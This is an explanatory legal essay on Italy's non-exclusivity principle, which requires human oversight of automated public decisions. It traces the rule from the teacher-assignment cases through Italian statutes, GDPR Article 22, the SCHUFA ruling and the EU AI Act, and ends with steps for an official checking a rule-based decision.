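# Human oversight and the non-exclusivity principle in automated public decisions

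## Where the rule that a human must be able to overrule the algorithm comes from

The non-exclusivity principle is a rule of Italian administrative law that allows public bodies to automate decisions only if the process involves a person who can check, confirm or refute the automated result. The Council of State (Consiglio di Stato), Italy's highest administrative court, set out the rule in December 2019 in a dispute over where schoolteachers had to work, and took it from European data protection law. Italian legislation then adopted it for public contracts in 2023. In 2025, a general law on artificial intelligence made a person solely responsible for decisions that a public body takes with AI.

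### The school recruitment plan of 2015

The dispute goes back to Law 107 of 2015, a school reform that authorised the education ministry to hire teachers on permanent contracts through an extraordinary national plan. After the ordinary round of hiring, phase B of the plan filled the posts that were still vacant. Phase C added posts to widen what schools offered and to cover short absences. Teachers filed one application for both phases, ranking all the provinces of Italy in order of preference. Those with the specialisation for support posts (for pupils with disabilities) also stated whether they preferred these or ordinary posts. The law required applicants to be matched to posts by going down their list of provinces in order and, in each province, looking for the types of post in the order they chose.

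The Consiglio di Stato's judgment no. 2270 (2019) decided a case brought by teachers from the Bari rankings who had asked to work in upper secondary schools. In phase B, the software assigned them to lower secondary schools, in subjects they had never taught and provinces far from home. In phase C, which began a few weeks later, teachers lower in the same rankings got the subject and home province they wanted. The Bari group complained that nobody knew how the algorithm worked, that no official had looked at their individual situations, and that the assignments came without a statement of reasons, the account of facts and law that an Italian public body must give for its decisions.

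In 2016 the ministry used software again, for a national transfer procedure, and again teachers were sent to distant provinces while posts stood open in the ones they had chosen. The teachers' union Gilda asked to see the algorithm. The ministry refused in September 2016, and the union challenged the refusal before the TAR Lazio, the administrative court for the region around Rome, which ruled in judgment 3769/2017 that the union had a right of access. According to Carloni (2020), in *I principi della legalità algoritmica*, the court reasoned that the algorithm counts as an administrative act in electronic form, so the ordinary right of access to public documents covers it, including its source code.

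Computer experts then examined the program. They found that parts of the code were missing and that the phases of the procedure used two different programming languages, according to a provincial coordinator of the union quoted in the local paper Molise Tabloid. This is one party's account of the experts' report. The experts could still read what the ministry handed over. Until then, the obstacle had been the ministry's refusal to release it.

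### The Lazio court and the Council of State disagree

Italy has a separate set of courts for disputes with public authorities. A regional administrative court (tribunale amministrativo regionale, or TAR) hears the case first and can annul a decision that breaks the law. These regional courts were created in 1971 (Savo Amodio, 2021). The Council of State hears the appeals. The Lazio regional court handles many challenges to decisions of national ministries, so it appears often in the teachers' litigation. Italian judges generally do not have to follow a higher court's ruling in someone else's case, so the two levels can disagree for some time, as they did over the teachers.

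The Lazio court's position took shape in 2018, in judgment 9224/2018, and the judges copied the key passage into later rulings. One of these was judgment 6606/2019, which a law journal printed as T.A.R. Lazio, *No all'utilizzo di algoritmi nei procedimenti amministrativi* (2019) ("No to the use of algorithms in administrative proceedings"). The court held that no real administrative activity had taken place, because the ministry had handed the whole procedure to "an impersonal algorithm". In its view, neither the complexity of the procedure nor the number of applicants could justify this. Even an algorithm set up to take account of personal circumstances, qualifications and scores could never secure the guarantees of participation, access and transparency in Law 241 of 1990, the general statute on administrative procedure. The court also objected that the algorithm gave people no reasons,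 so neither the affected person nor a judge hearing their challenge could follow the logic of the decision, which weakens the constitutional right of defence.

In September 2019 the court addressed the same issue again in judgment 10964/2019, which Carloni quotes. It held that computer procedures can never fully replace the fact-finding and judgement of a human official, even if the procedures were perfect. Computers may only assist the official, a principle Italian lawyers call *strumentalità* (instrumentality). Carloni thinks this reading may be too categorical, and cites another scholar who found its absoluteness striking.

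This reasoning combines two objections, that no official took part and that nobody could give reasons for the result. Either can apply without the other. A ministry could explain a fully automatic assignment in detail, and an official could sign an assignment without being able to explain it. The Council of State had already separated the two objections five months before judgment 10964.

In April 2019 the Consiglio di Stato decided the Bari teachers' appeal in judgment 2270. The judges welcomed automation, at least for what they called serial or standardised procedures, which involve large numbers of applications, data that anyone can verify, and no discretion (the room the law leaves a public body to weigh interests and choose between lawful outcomes). They said that computer procedures leading directly to the final decision should be encouraged for such work, because they save time and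 rule out negligence or bad faith by officials. They even held that Article 97 of the Constitution, on good administration, calls for no human intervention when many applications are simply sorted by preset rules. Carloni traces this view to a 1995 ruling of the Consiglio di Stato, in which the judges observed that a machine doing repetitive work does not lose attention as people do.

The judges attached conditions to this permission, based on their view that an algorithm is a general administrative rule in mathematical form, which people build and the machine only applies. The ordinary principles of administrative law, including reasonableness and proportionality, therefore govern it. Because a computer has no discretion, the algorithm must provide a definite solution for every possible case, however improbable, and the public body must exercise any discretion when it designs the tool. The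 body must be able to translate the technical formula into the legal rule behind it, in terms that citizens and judges can understand. The court must be able to review everything from how the program was built to the data that was entered.

The ministry lost because it had not met those conditions. Nobody could work out why teachers' legitimate expectations had not been met, and the Council held that this was enough by itself to invalidate the procedure. The results also seemed to contradict the statute, which required the ministry to go down each applicant's list. The Council found indirect confirmation in what had happened during the case. In August 2017 it had ordered the ministry to look again for suitable local posts, "beyond computer automatisms", and a year later a regional manager corrected the assignments and placed the teachers in upper secondary schools.

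At this stage, Italian law did not require a person to take part in each decision. People wrote and tested the rule beforehand, and a judge could review it afterwards.

### The judgment of December 2019

Eight months later, the same section of the Council considered the 2016 transfers. The Lazio court had ruled for the teachers, and the ministry appealed, arguing that the algorithm was merely its directives in mathematical form. In *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472* (2019), the Consiglio di Stato's judges dismissed the appeal, but on different grounds from the lower court's. They declined to apply the whole of Law 241 to algorithmic decisions because it predated the technology. They also set aside the lower court's allusions to Orwell and asked for a less emotional approach.

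The Council went further on discretion than it had in April. It saw no reason in principle to limit algorithms to non-discretionary decisions, and thought that technical assessments in particular might benefit from them. It was also more skeptical that algorithms are neutral, because choosing a model, selecting data and interpreting the data all involve values, conscious or not. Carloni reads the judgment as a trade in which the Council allowed algorithms into central public decisions but set stricter standards of legality.

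The standard consists of three principles, which the Consiglio di Stato drew from European law, mostly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data.

- **Knowability.** Everyone has the right to know that an automated decision process concerns them, and to receive meaningful information about its logic. The information has to be comprehensible, and a software company's trade secrets are no defence, because a company that puts its tools at the service of public power accepts the transparency that comes with it.
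- **Non-exclusivity.** An automated decision that affects a person significantly may not rest on the automated process alone.
- **Non-discrimination.** Even a comprehensible algorithm with a human beside it must not discriminate. The body should use suitable statistical methods and correct the factors that make its data inaccurate.

The non-exclusivity principle comes from Article 22 of the GDPR. Its first paragraph gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Council turned this individual right into a condition on the public body. Since people may not have to accept decisions without human involvement, somebody must always answer for the decision and be able to verify its logic and its legitimacy (*legittimità*, here meaning conformity with the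 law). The Council also required the process to contain, in any case, "un contributo umano capace di controllare, validare ovvero smentire la decisione automatica" (a human contribution able to check, confirm or refute the automatic decision).

The Council's rule derives only loosely from Article 22; it is broader in one respect and less demanding in another. Article 22 protects only natural persons and has exceptions, for example where a law authorises the automated decision and adds safeguards, whereas the Council's rule applies "in any case", without exceptions. But as Carloni points out, the Council's wording allows human involvement to be limited to controlling and validating a result the machine has already produced. An official who looks over a completed output could therefore satisfy the Council's rule, but whether that review takes the decision outside Article 22 is a separate question.

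The judgment itself contains a second tension, over whether a person must act or only be able to. The Consiglio di Stato explained its principle using the computing phrase "human in the loop", which it defined as a model in which the machine must interact with a human being to produce its result. Under that model, nothing takes effect until a person has acted. But the formula about checking and refuting speaks of a contribution *capable* of doing these things, and a person can be capable of checking an output without ever doing so. An official who has the authority to refute an output but has never opened a file satisfies the formula on one reading and fails it on another. The judges treated the two ideas as though they were the same. They also mentioned Loomis, an American case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a computer-generated risk score so long as the score did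 not determine the sentence. This third version of the idea concerns how much weight the output may carry.

This ambiguity did not affect the outcome, because the Council ruled against the 2016 procedure once more for its opacity, not for the lack of human involvement. The ministry had assumed that its algorithm matched the law, but it had to prove and illustrate this on the technical level, at least by disclosing the instructions it gave and how the program worked. The non-exclusivity principle therefore entered Italian law as a general statement that was not tested on facts, and the Council did not have to decide what an official would have needed to see or do for the human contribution to count. In February 2020, the Council repeated the three principles in nearly the same words in judgment 881/2020, which also concerned teacher transfers.

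Teachers may find it harder to bring such cases to the administrative courts in future. In the Bari case, it was doubtful whether these courts had jurisdiction over the assignments, but the Consiglio di Stato could not examine the question because the lower court had passed over it and the ministry had not raised it on appeal. In a 2023 case about the program that assigns substitute teachers, however, Marongiu reports that the Lazio court treated the software as a private-law act of the ministry as employer and sent the dispute to the ordinary courts.

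### Three kinds of software

Algorithms differ greatly in what an official can do with their output, and the cases that established the rule all concerned the simplest kind.

A *rule-based system* applies conditions that people wrote in advance. The matching rule of Law 107 is an example. If a teacher lists Bari, then Brindisi, then Rome, and prefers ordinary posts to support posts, the program waits for the teacher's turn in the ranking and then looks for an ordinary post in Bari, a support post in Bari, an ordinary post in Brindisi, and so on, stopping at the first free post. Anyone with the ranking and the list of vacancies can repeat this on paper and get the same answer. If the program sends the teacher to Rome while a post in Brindisi is free, it has made a mistake, and a person checking the result can find the step where it happened.

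A *machine-learning system* has no such list of conditions. Fitting it to data determines how it turns inputs into outputs. Galetta and D'Ancona (2026) report in *Italy*, their chapter of a comparative survey, that the Italian tax authority uses machine-learning algorithms to look for suspicious patterns. Suppose that engineers feed such a tool past tax returns and the audit results, and that a fitting procedure adjusts many thousands of numerical weights until the scores separate fraudulent returns from honest ones as well as they can. A new return then gets a score of 0.83. An official can rerun the calculation and get 0.83 again, but cannot point to a condition that the taxpayer met, because nobody wrote one.

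A *self-learning system* is a machine-learning system that keeps changing its own parameters while in use. If the same tool readjusts its weights whenever an audit closes, the return that scored 0.83 in March may score 0.61 in May, even though its figures haven't changed. To repeat the March calculation, the official would need a copy of the system as it was in March.

Italian legal writing often merges these last two kinds. Carloni contrasts instructions that one can know and repeat with "self-learning" paths that are to some extent creative and not fully predictable, and calls the latter machine learning. The Council of State did much the same in judgment 7891/2021, on the meaning of "algorithm" in the clauses of a tender (discussed in Filicetti's 2023 case note, *Sulla definizione di algoritmo*). The judges described an ordinary algorithm as a finite sequence of unambiguous instructions,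 and artificial intelligence as constantly working out new criteria of inference from data. "Constantly" fits a self-learning system, but many machine-learning systems do not change between releases, which makes a considerable difference to an official who has to reconstruct a decision months later.

The teachers' software applied fixed rules. The ministry described it as its directives in mathematical form, and the statute spelled out the order of steps. *La Pubblica Amministrazione “al varco” dell’Industria 4.0* (Maglione, 2020), a study of the litigation, deliberately covers only decisions without discretion, since these were the ones Italian administrations had automated. Maglione sharply distinguishes them from systems that learn, believing that such systems open very different prospects.

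Much of the courts' reasoning depends on the teachers' program having been rule-based. When the Consiglio di Stato wrote in April 2019 that people build the rule and the machine only applies it, it described such a system correctly. The demand that the public body translate the technical formula into a legal rule also suited the teachers' program, because the formula was based on a legal rule. Judgment 2270 mentions progressive learning and deep learning once, in a parenthesis, as a case where the body must test and update with particular care. The December judgment discussed predictive models only in general remarks about neutrality. The judges therefore wrote a principle for all algorithms while considering one that a clerk could have checked by hand if the ministry had disclosed the rules.

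### The principle in statute

For some years, no statute set out the principle. Marchetti (2021), in *La garanzia dello human in the loop*, described Italy as having no general regulation, which left the courts to regulate after the fact. The closest thing to a legal basis for automation was Article 3-bis of Law 241, which requires public bodies to use computer tools for efficiency. Galetta and Pinotti (2023) accept that this is enough for automation within a procedure, because public bodies are free to organise their internal work, but not for the automated adoption of the final decision.

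Legislation first filled the gap in procurement, through Legislative Decree 36 of 2023, the Public Contracts Code. The Code governs how public bodies buy works, goods and services. Article 30 requires them to automate their activities where possible, including with artificial intelligence, and Article 19(7) extends this to the evaluation of tenders. Galetta and D'Ancona call Article 30 the most important provision on the matter and note that it mirrors the case law. Article 30(3) lists knowability and comprehensibility, non-exclusivity and non-discrimination, in the same order as the Council of State. It defines non-exclusivity almost word for word as the judges had, requiring in any case a human contribution capable of checking, confirming or refuting the automated decision.

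Article 30 gives the right to know about the automated process to every "economic operator", meaning any business that bids. A limited company has no rights under Article 22 of the GDPR, so in procurement the principle now protects parties that its original source leaves out. The principle also covers a wide range of decisions. Benelli (2025), a collection of case-law extracts, places Article 30 under a heading on the use of AI in both discretionary and non-discretionary administrative activity.

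Law 132 of 23 September 2025, Italy's general statute on artificial intelligence, reaches a similar result by different means. Under Article 14, public administrations must use AI to work faster and better, and must ensure that people know how it works and that its use is traceable. The article's second paragraph gives AI only an instrumental role, in support of human work. The person must stay free to decide, and alone answers for any measure or procedure that involved AI. The legislature has thus taken up the Lazio court's word "instrumental" and partly returned to the position of the judges whom the Council corrected in 2019, though without their ban. Galetta and D'Ancona read the new law as confirming the traditional Italian view that technology serves decisions for which human officials remain responsible.

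Article 30 requires the process to include a certain capacity but does not specify who must have it. Article 14(2) makes one official solely responsible for the decision, but it does not repeat the verbs "check, confirm or refute" or give that official a specific right to see how the system reached its output.

Law 132 and the Council's judgments also cover different software. Law 132 uses the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system, which requires that the system infer from its inputs how to generate outputs. A program that only follows rules people wrote does not obviously infer anything, and the AI Act's recitals suggest excluding such programs. On that reading, Article 14(2) would not cover the software that sent the Bari teachers across the country, and an official in charge of it today would have to rely on the Council's judgments for the duty to check.

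## Deciding whether a human check is required

A public body that uses software in its decisions may have to comply with several sets of rules: the Council of State's non-exclusivity principle, Article 30 of the Public Contracts Code, Article 22 of the GDPR, Law 132 and, from December 2027, the oversight duties in the EU AI Act. These rules apply under different conditions, so a system can be subject to one but not another.

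Suppose a city pays housing benefit and buys fraud-risk scores from a company whose machine-learning system rates each applicant from 0 to 100. An official sees the score and the file, grants or refuses the benefit, and signs the decision. To find out whether the law requires this official to make a real check, the city must first determine how the law classifies the score.

### Decision or decision support

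In judgment 4857 of 4 June 2025, the Council of State distinguished algorithmic administrative decisions from algorithms that only support decisions left "rigorosamente" (strictly) to people. In a passage quoted in *I sistemi di intelligenza artificiale nella giurisprudenza amministrativa* (Benelli), the judges treated support tools as part of the traditional approach, in which computers assist ordinary administrative work. *Principio antropocentrico, riserva di umanità e decisione algoritmica* (Ragone, 2026) explains that Article 30's provisions on transparency, non-exclusivity and judicial review therefore apply only to algorithmic decisions proper. If a tool only supports a decision, that decision belongs to the human decision-making body that used the tool to investigate.

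This makes sense for a program that adds up bidders' points for a committee, because the committee supplies the human contribution. It works less well for a tool like the fraud score, which the city can call decision support because an official signs every refusal. The principle requiring a genuine human contribution then no longer applies, so a public body could avoid the duty to check simply by claiming that somebody checks. Much therefore depends on how seriously a court takes the word "strictly".

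The label may also affect what the person subject to a decision can see. In the same judgment, the Council accepted that a public body may buy proprietary software and leave the rights in the source code with the supplier. The supplier can then refuse to show the code to third parties to protect industrial secrets. In December 2019 the Council had rejected trade secrets as a defence.

Other Italian judges have ruled differently. In judgment 7003/2022, also among Benelli's extracts, the regional administrative court in Naples held that even an algorithm that only serves a human decision may not lower the protections of administrative procedure, and it listed non-exclusivity among them. According to Ragone, another section of the Council held in judgment 4929/2025, issued on the same day as judgment 4857, that using algorithms does not release a public body from giving reasons or from full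 responsibility for the decision. So a body that successfully labels its system as support still owes the affected person a statement of reasons.

Law 132, enacted three months later, is hard to reconcile with judgment 4857 because it allows public administrations to use AI only in a supporting role. If every lawful use of AI is support, and Article 30's principles do not apply to support, those principles would never apply to AI. The legislature can hardly have intended this, since Article 30 mentions artificial intelligence by name. A more plausible reading is that "support" in Law 132 describes how officials must treat AI, whereas in judgment 4857 it describes tools that actually leave the decision to officials.

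### Solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only a "decision" based solely on automated processing. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, read "decision" broadly in December 2023.

The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), in case C-634/21, concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates how likely people are to pay their debts. A lender had rejected an applicant, OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The agency told OQ the score and the general method but kept the factors and their weights secret. OQ complained to Hesse's data protection authority, which took no action. OQ then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was itself a decision under Article 22. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its clients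 made the decisions.

The CJEU disagreed. In passages quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the judges saw "a risk of circumventing Article 22" if the score counted as a preparatory act and only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The affected person would lose protection, because SCHUFA would not be deciding and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated. The judges noted that an insufficient score led to a refusal "in almost all cases". They concluded that producing the score is an automated decision if the client "draws strongly" on it.

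The housing benefit score could therefore count as support under the Council of State's test and as a decision under the CJEU's. Under judgment 4857, the city would argue that the score is support because its official has the power to decide. Under SCHUFA, if the city refuses nearly everyone with a high score, the company took a decision when it calculated the number. The results differ because the Council asked who holds the power to decide, while the CJEU asked what happens to people once the score exists.

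The two rulings do not contradict each other, because one interprets an Italian procurement article and the other an EU regulation. A public body must comply with both. But Article 22 protects only natural persons, so a company that loses a public contract because of a score cannot rely on SCHUFA. For that company, the classification under judgment 4857 may determine whether the non-exclusivity principle applies.

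SCHUFA leaves two points open. First, the CJEU set no threshold for when a decision draws "strongly" on a score. If the city refuses 97 of every 100 applicants who score above 80, the ruling probably applies, but if it refuses 60, the answer is unclear. Even a 97% refusal rate is ambiguous, because officials who investigate every file thoroughly will mostly agree with an accurate system. Second, the CJEU reasoned from a situation with three parties, in which the scorer and the decision-maker were separate. If the city calculated the score itself, that separation would disappear, and the question would be whether the official's involvement prevents the refusal from being solely automated.

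Public bodies can consult the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), which use the test of whether human involvement is meaningful. The Working Party was the group of European data protection authorities that the European Data Protection Board replaced in 2018. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*, a law firm's summary of the draft, gives the elements of the test. Oversight must be more than a token gesture, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and the review should cover all the relevant data, including anything the affected person adds.

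The regulators also wrote that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". Privacy International (2017), a campaign group, welcomed this sentence in its response to the draft but asked for a clearer distinction between solely automated decisions and human decisions that use a profile. In the regulators' example, a person who decides on a loan using an automatically produced profile is making a decision based on profiling, whereas Article 22 applies if an algorithm decides and the answer goes out without meaningful human input. SCHUFA made this distinction less clear six years later, because a profile that a bank follows almost every time can now count as the decision itself.

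The United Kingdom, which kept the GDPR in domestic law after leaving the EU, put the regulators' term "meaningful" into statute. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision, and ministers may make regulations on what counts as meaningful. The Act therefore makes the weight of the profile relevant, much as the CJEU did, but sets no threshold. It also relaxed the rules on solely automated decisions with significant effects. Organisations may generally take them if they inform people and allow them to comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health data.

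### The exceptions in Article 22

If the decision is solely automated, the city may still be able to rely on an exception. Bird & Bird's *Article 29 Working Party Guidelines on Automated Decision-Making and Profiling* notes that the regulators read Article 22 as a prohibition, not as a right that people have to invoke. The CJEU took the same view in SCHUFA. An organisation may take such a decision only if one of these conditions holds:

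- the decision is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person, and the regulators interpret "necessary" narrowly;
- EU or national law authorises it;
- the person has explicitly consented.

Public bodies can seldom use the contract and consent exceptions. The city owes housing benefit under a statute, not a contract. According to the GDPR's recitals, people are unlikely to consent freely when a public authority has much more power than they do, and an applicant who needs help with the rent is in that position. The remaining exception is authorisation by law, and that law must contain suitable safeguards for the person's rights and interests.

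Where an organisation relies on contract or consent, it must let people obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. In those cases, the GDPR therefore allows an automated decision to come first, with a person reviewing it afterwards if someone asks.

Italian law goes further, since the Council of State's phrase "in any case" rules out these exceptions. Under Legislative Decree 103 of 2024, which governs non-tax inspections of businesses, automated decisions on whether a business has met its obligations must also comply with Article 22. This extends the article's protection to companies.

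In judgment 1895/2026, the Lazio regional court based human control of automated decisions on Articles 3, 24 and 97 of the Italian Constitution, which concern equality, the right of defence and good administration. Ragone considers this the most systematic ruling so far. If the principle were only a judge's reading of ordinary law, parliament could displace it with a clear later statute. If higher courts adopt the Lazio court's reasoning, however, a statute that authorised full automation could meet the GDPR exception and still face a constitutional challenge.

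### Decisions without discretion

The Council's case law is less consistent than the words "in any case" suggest. In judgment 2270 of April 2019, the Council accepted full automation of standardised decisions without discretion, and the December 2019 judgment did not simply replace that ruling. Benelli cites a passage from judgment 881/2020 that encourages procedures leading "directly to the final decision" in repetitive work without discretion, but the same judgment also repeats the non-exclusivity principle.

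The two positions are compatible if the principle requires only that a person be able to check the result. The ministry would need an official who could retrace and correct an assignment when a teacher complained, but the official would not have to approve each assignment beforehand. This is a workable protection for a rule-based system. If the principle requires a human in the loop, the April ruling loses most of its effect, because an official would again have to process thousands of identical applications, the work the Council wanted computers to take over.

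A body that hopes to avoid individual checks because it has no discretion must also establish that it has none. In judgment 2953/2024 the Council questioned whether the distinction between discretionary and non-discretionary decisions still holds, since every exercise of public authority involves at least establishing facts and checking that the choice serves the law's purpose. The Naples court located the discretion earlier, in the choice of the algorithm's parameters, and wanted procedural guarantees to apply at that stage. A rule that grants housing benefit to households with an income below €15,000 leaves an official nothing to weigh. A rule that sends every applicant with a fraud score above 80 for investigation looks just as mechanical, but it depends on someone's choice of the threshold and of the data behind the score.

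Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows a public authority to issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment (room to judge whether a broad legal term fits the facts). Section 24 also requires the authority to consider significant facts that the person affected reports and the automatic procedure would miss. Under a similar rule, German tax offices may issue fully automatic tax assessments unless there is reason for an official to handle the case.

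Under the German model, software could have assigned the Bari teachers without any official if a statute allowed it, but discretionary decisions could not be fully automated. Italy's Council allows algorithms in both discretionary and non-discretionary decisions and requires human involvement in both. France focuses instead on restricting self-learning systems. The German approach reserves officials' time for decisions that need judgment, but it does not solve the problem of officials who approve decisions in name only. Section 35a governs fully automated acts, so an authority that adds a signature to each one can argue that the section no longer applies.

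### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The AI Act's oversight duties depend on a system's purpose, even when a person makes the final decision. According to *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, most of the public systems the Act treats as high-risk are listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas. These include education, employment, law enforcement, and access to essential public services and benefits.

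The city's fraud score is close to an example in the European Commission's *Essential Services* guidance. A system that flags benefit applications for possible fraud is high-risk even if a case handler examines each flagged application, because the flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. The same goes for a system that recommends whether to grant unemployment benefit. The AI Act therefore clearly covers tools that a public body might describe as mere support under judgment 4857.

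Some support tools are exempt from the high-risk rules. A chatbot that gives a case handler factual information, such as the applicant's age, is exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task, but a chatbot that answers legal questions about the applicant's entitlement is high-risk. A tool that summarises medical reports is also exempt, provided that the case handler reviews the relevant information in the reports before deciding. This exemption depends on a human check, so the reason for it disappears if officials in practice read only the summaries.

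The fraud score does not qualify for this exemption because it profiles people. *High-risk AI systems*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, explains that an Annex III system that profiles individuals always counts as high-risk. Companies again get less protection, since the Commission places systems that assess only companies' reimbursement claims outside this category.

Two articles then divide the work of oversight. Article 14 is mainly about design and addresses the provider, the company that develops the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply the system in a form that enables the people overseeing it, as appropriate and proportionate, to do the following:

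- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene or stop it safely.

Under Article 26, the deployer, here the city, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The city must also monitor the system, keep any logs it controls for at least six months, and tell applicants that it uses the system to help decide their cases. It must suspend use if it has reason to think that the system, even when used as instructed, may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. If the Act requires a high-risk system to be registered in the EU database, a public authority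 may not use it unregistered.

Like the Council's formula, these provisions ensure that the official can override the score, but neither article contains a general duty to check every score before acting on it. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise the uneven division of responsibility for automation bias between providers and deployers. The provider must enable the official to be aware of the bias, but the city sets the official's caseload and targets, which may matter more.

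The Act is stricter about biometric identification, where a system matches a face or another physical feature to a name. Two competent people must separately confirm the match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, migration, border control and asylum. Even with a waiver, police who search recorded footage for a suspect may not base a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the system's output.

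None of these oversight duties applies yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) recounts that they were due to start on 2 August 2026, but that on 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July 2026, moved the start for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Its recitals attribute the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national supervisory authorities. The same regulation weakened the Act's separate duty on AI literacy, so employers must support their staff's learning but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level, although Article 26 still requires overseers to be competent and trained.

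Systems on the market or in service before the starting date come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, except that high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if it doesn't. The 2030 deadline applies only to these earlier systems, although Cooley's table gives it for public authorities' high-risk systems generally. If the city introduces the fraud score in 2027 and the supplier doesn't significantly change its design, the city has until August 2030. A new type of system first introduced in 2028 would have to comply from the first day. Until the Act applies to the score, the official's duty to check depends on the GDPR and Italian law.

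### Decisions that may not be delegated

These rules all set conditions for using a system. Some Italian scholars argue for a stronger limit, the "reserve of humanity" (*riserva di umanità*), under which public bodies may not delegate certain decisions to a machine however well someone supervises it. Rossa, in *Note sul principio di non esclusività algoritmica*, presents it as a guiding criterion for the public use of AI. Ragone says the reserve determines whether an official may hand over the function at all, and distinguishes it from human oversight, which regulates how the official works with a system.

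Ragone argues that some decisions require a person to weigh conflicting interests and consider individual circumstances, and that a decision affecting fundamental rights needs a responsible author to be democratically legitimate. The clearest statutory support is Article 15 of Law 132, which leaves every judgement on facts, evidence and the interpretation of the law in court proceedings to the judge. Ragone interprets Article 14, on public administration, similarly.

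The administrative case law supports the idea less firmly. Judgment 2270 goes against it, and Ragone acknowledges that the apparent unity of the rulings is partly a reconstruction after the event. Ragone also ties the argument that only people can weigh interests to the present stage of technology, so it could weaken as systems improve. The argument from responsibility is more durable, but by itself it requires only that somebody answer for the decision, and an official can answer for a decision that a machine effectively made.

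Ragone therefore proposes a test for whether a decision is really human. The official must have understood the limits and conditions of the system, judged its output critically in light of the particular case, been really able to depart from it, and taken full legal responsibility. For the housing benefit official, these requirements go well beyond the sole responsibility that Article 14(2) of Law 132 imposes.

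## How an official checks a decision made by fixed rules

Ragone's test requires the official to judge a system's output critically, which is easiest with a rule-based system because the official can retrace its steps. Primerano (2026), in *The transition towards a model of administrative decision based on algorithms*, describes the simplest algorithms as deterministic, meaning that each input allows only one next step, so the machine can reach only one result.

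A repeatable result is not enough for an official to check a decision. Carullo (2021), in *Decisione amministrativa e intelligenza artificiale*, points out that computer scientists also call many machine-learning models deterministic, because a finished model gives the same output for the same input. Carullo prefers the term "conditional algorithms" for programs made of if-then instructions. Anyone with the technical skills can read and verify these instructions before use, even if another program wrote them.

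### Logic and legitimacy

In December 2019 the Consiglio di Stato wrote that the body with the power to decide must be able to verify the "logicità e legittimità" (logic and legitimacy) of what it entrusts to the algorithm. The judges defined neither word, and two paragraphs later they wrote "logic and correctness" instead. In its April judgment, the Consiglio di Stato had used "logic" in another sense, writing that a court should first examine whether the computer process was correct, and then whether the rule behind it was logical and reasonable.

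It helps for an official to check the logic of a decision separately from its legitimacy. The logic is sound if the output follows from the rule and the data, and the decision is legitimate if both the rule and the result conform to the law. Whether the rule is reasonable is a question of legitimacy here, because the Council holds algorithms to the same principles as other administrative rules.

Primerano describes the technical rule as discretion that the public body exercises in advance and that then constrains its later decisions. An official therefore has no ground for refuting the output merely because they would have preferred another lawful rule.

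### Before the system goes into use

Much of the work comes before any official opens a case, when someone has to translate the law into code. Small mistakes are easy to make at this stage. A programmer can write Law 107's matching rule as two nested loops, with provinces in the outer loop and types of post in the inner one. If the loops are swapped, the program searches every province for an ordinary post before it checks for any support post. A teacher who put Bari first and preferred ordinary posts could then be given an ordinary post in Rome while a support post in Bari stood empty. The program would run without an error message, and the result would look plausible.

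The April judgment requires a translation into legal terms, which can make such mistakes visible. The translation could be a document that sets each provision beside the instruction that applies it. The judges also wanted the body to be able to show who wrote the algorithm, how they developed it, which priorities they gave it and which data they selected as relevant.

The judgment also calls for constant tests and updates. Since the algorithm must provide for every possible case, the testers need a list of difficult ones, such as two teachers with the same number of points, or a teacher who listed only provinces where no posts remain. Without a rule for ties, many sorting routines leave tied teachers in the order they were entered in the file, and that arbitrary order decides who works near home.

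According to the news site Blitz Quotidiano, a team of legal and IT experts built the teachers' software, and before teachers applied, the ministry ran simulations to see what effect it might have. This testing did not prevent the disputed assignments. Such simulations can show how many teachers will have to move, but to find coding errors, testers need cases whose correct answers they have already worked out by hand.

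A coding mistake matters more than a clerk's misreading of a single application because it recurs in every case that meets the same condition. Nicotra and Varone (2019), in *L'algoritmo, intelligente ma non troppo*, accept that automation reduces negligent mistakes, but only if the administration designed the algorithm correctly.

Galetta and D'Ancona cite a 2023 ruling in which the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for civil and criminal cases, allowed automatic decisions on traffic violations only if the detection device had technical approval. The Council of State did not require similar approval for administrative software in 2019, so the body that wants to use a program also decides whether it has passed its tests.

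Good records are necessary because rules and programs change. If parliament changes the preference rule in June, an official who reviews a May decision in September needs the May version of the program and the May data.

### Checking one decision

The order of the steps below is reconstructed from what the judges said an official or a court must be able to verify. Neither judgment sets out a sequence.

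1. Confirm the input data. The official compares what the program received with the application and the original records. The April judgment names the entry and validity of data among the things a court must examine, so the official has reason to examine them first.
2. Identify the rule that the program applied, including the version in use on that date and the legal provision behind it.
3. Recompute the result from the confirmed data, by hand or in a spreadsheet, without starting from the program's answer.
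4. Compare the rule and the result with the statute.
5. Look for relevant facts that the rule ignores.
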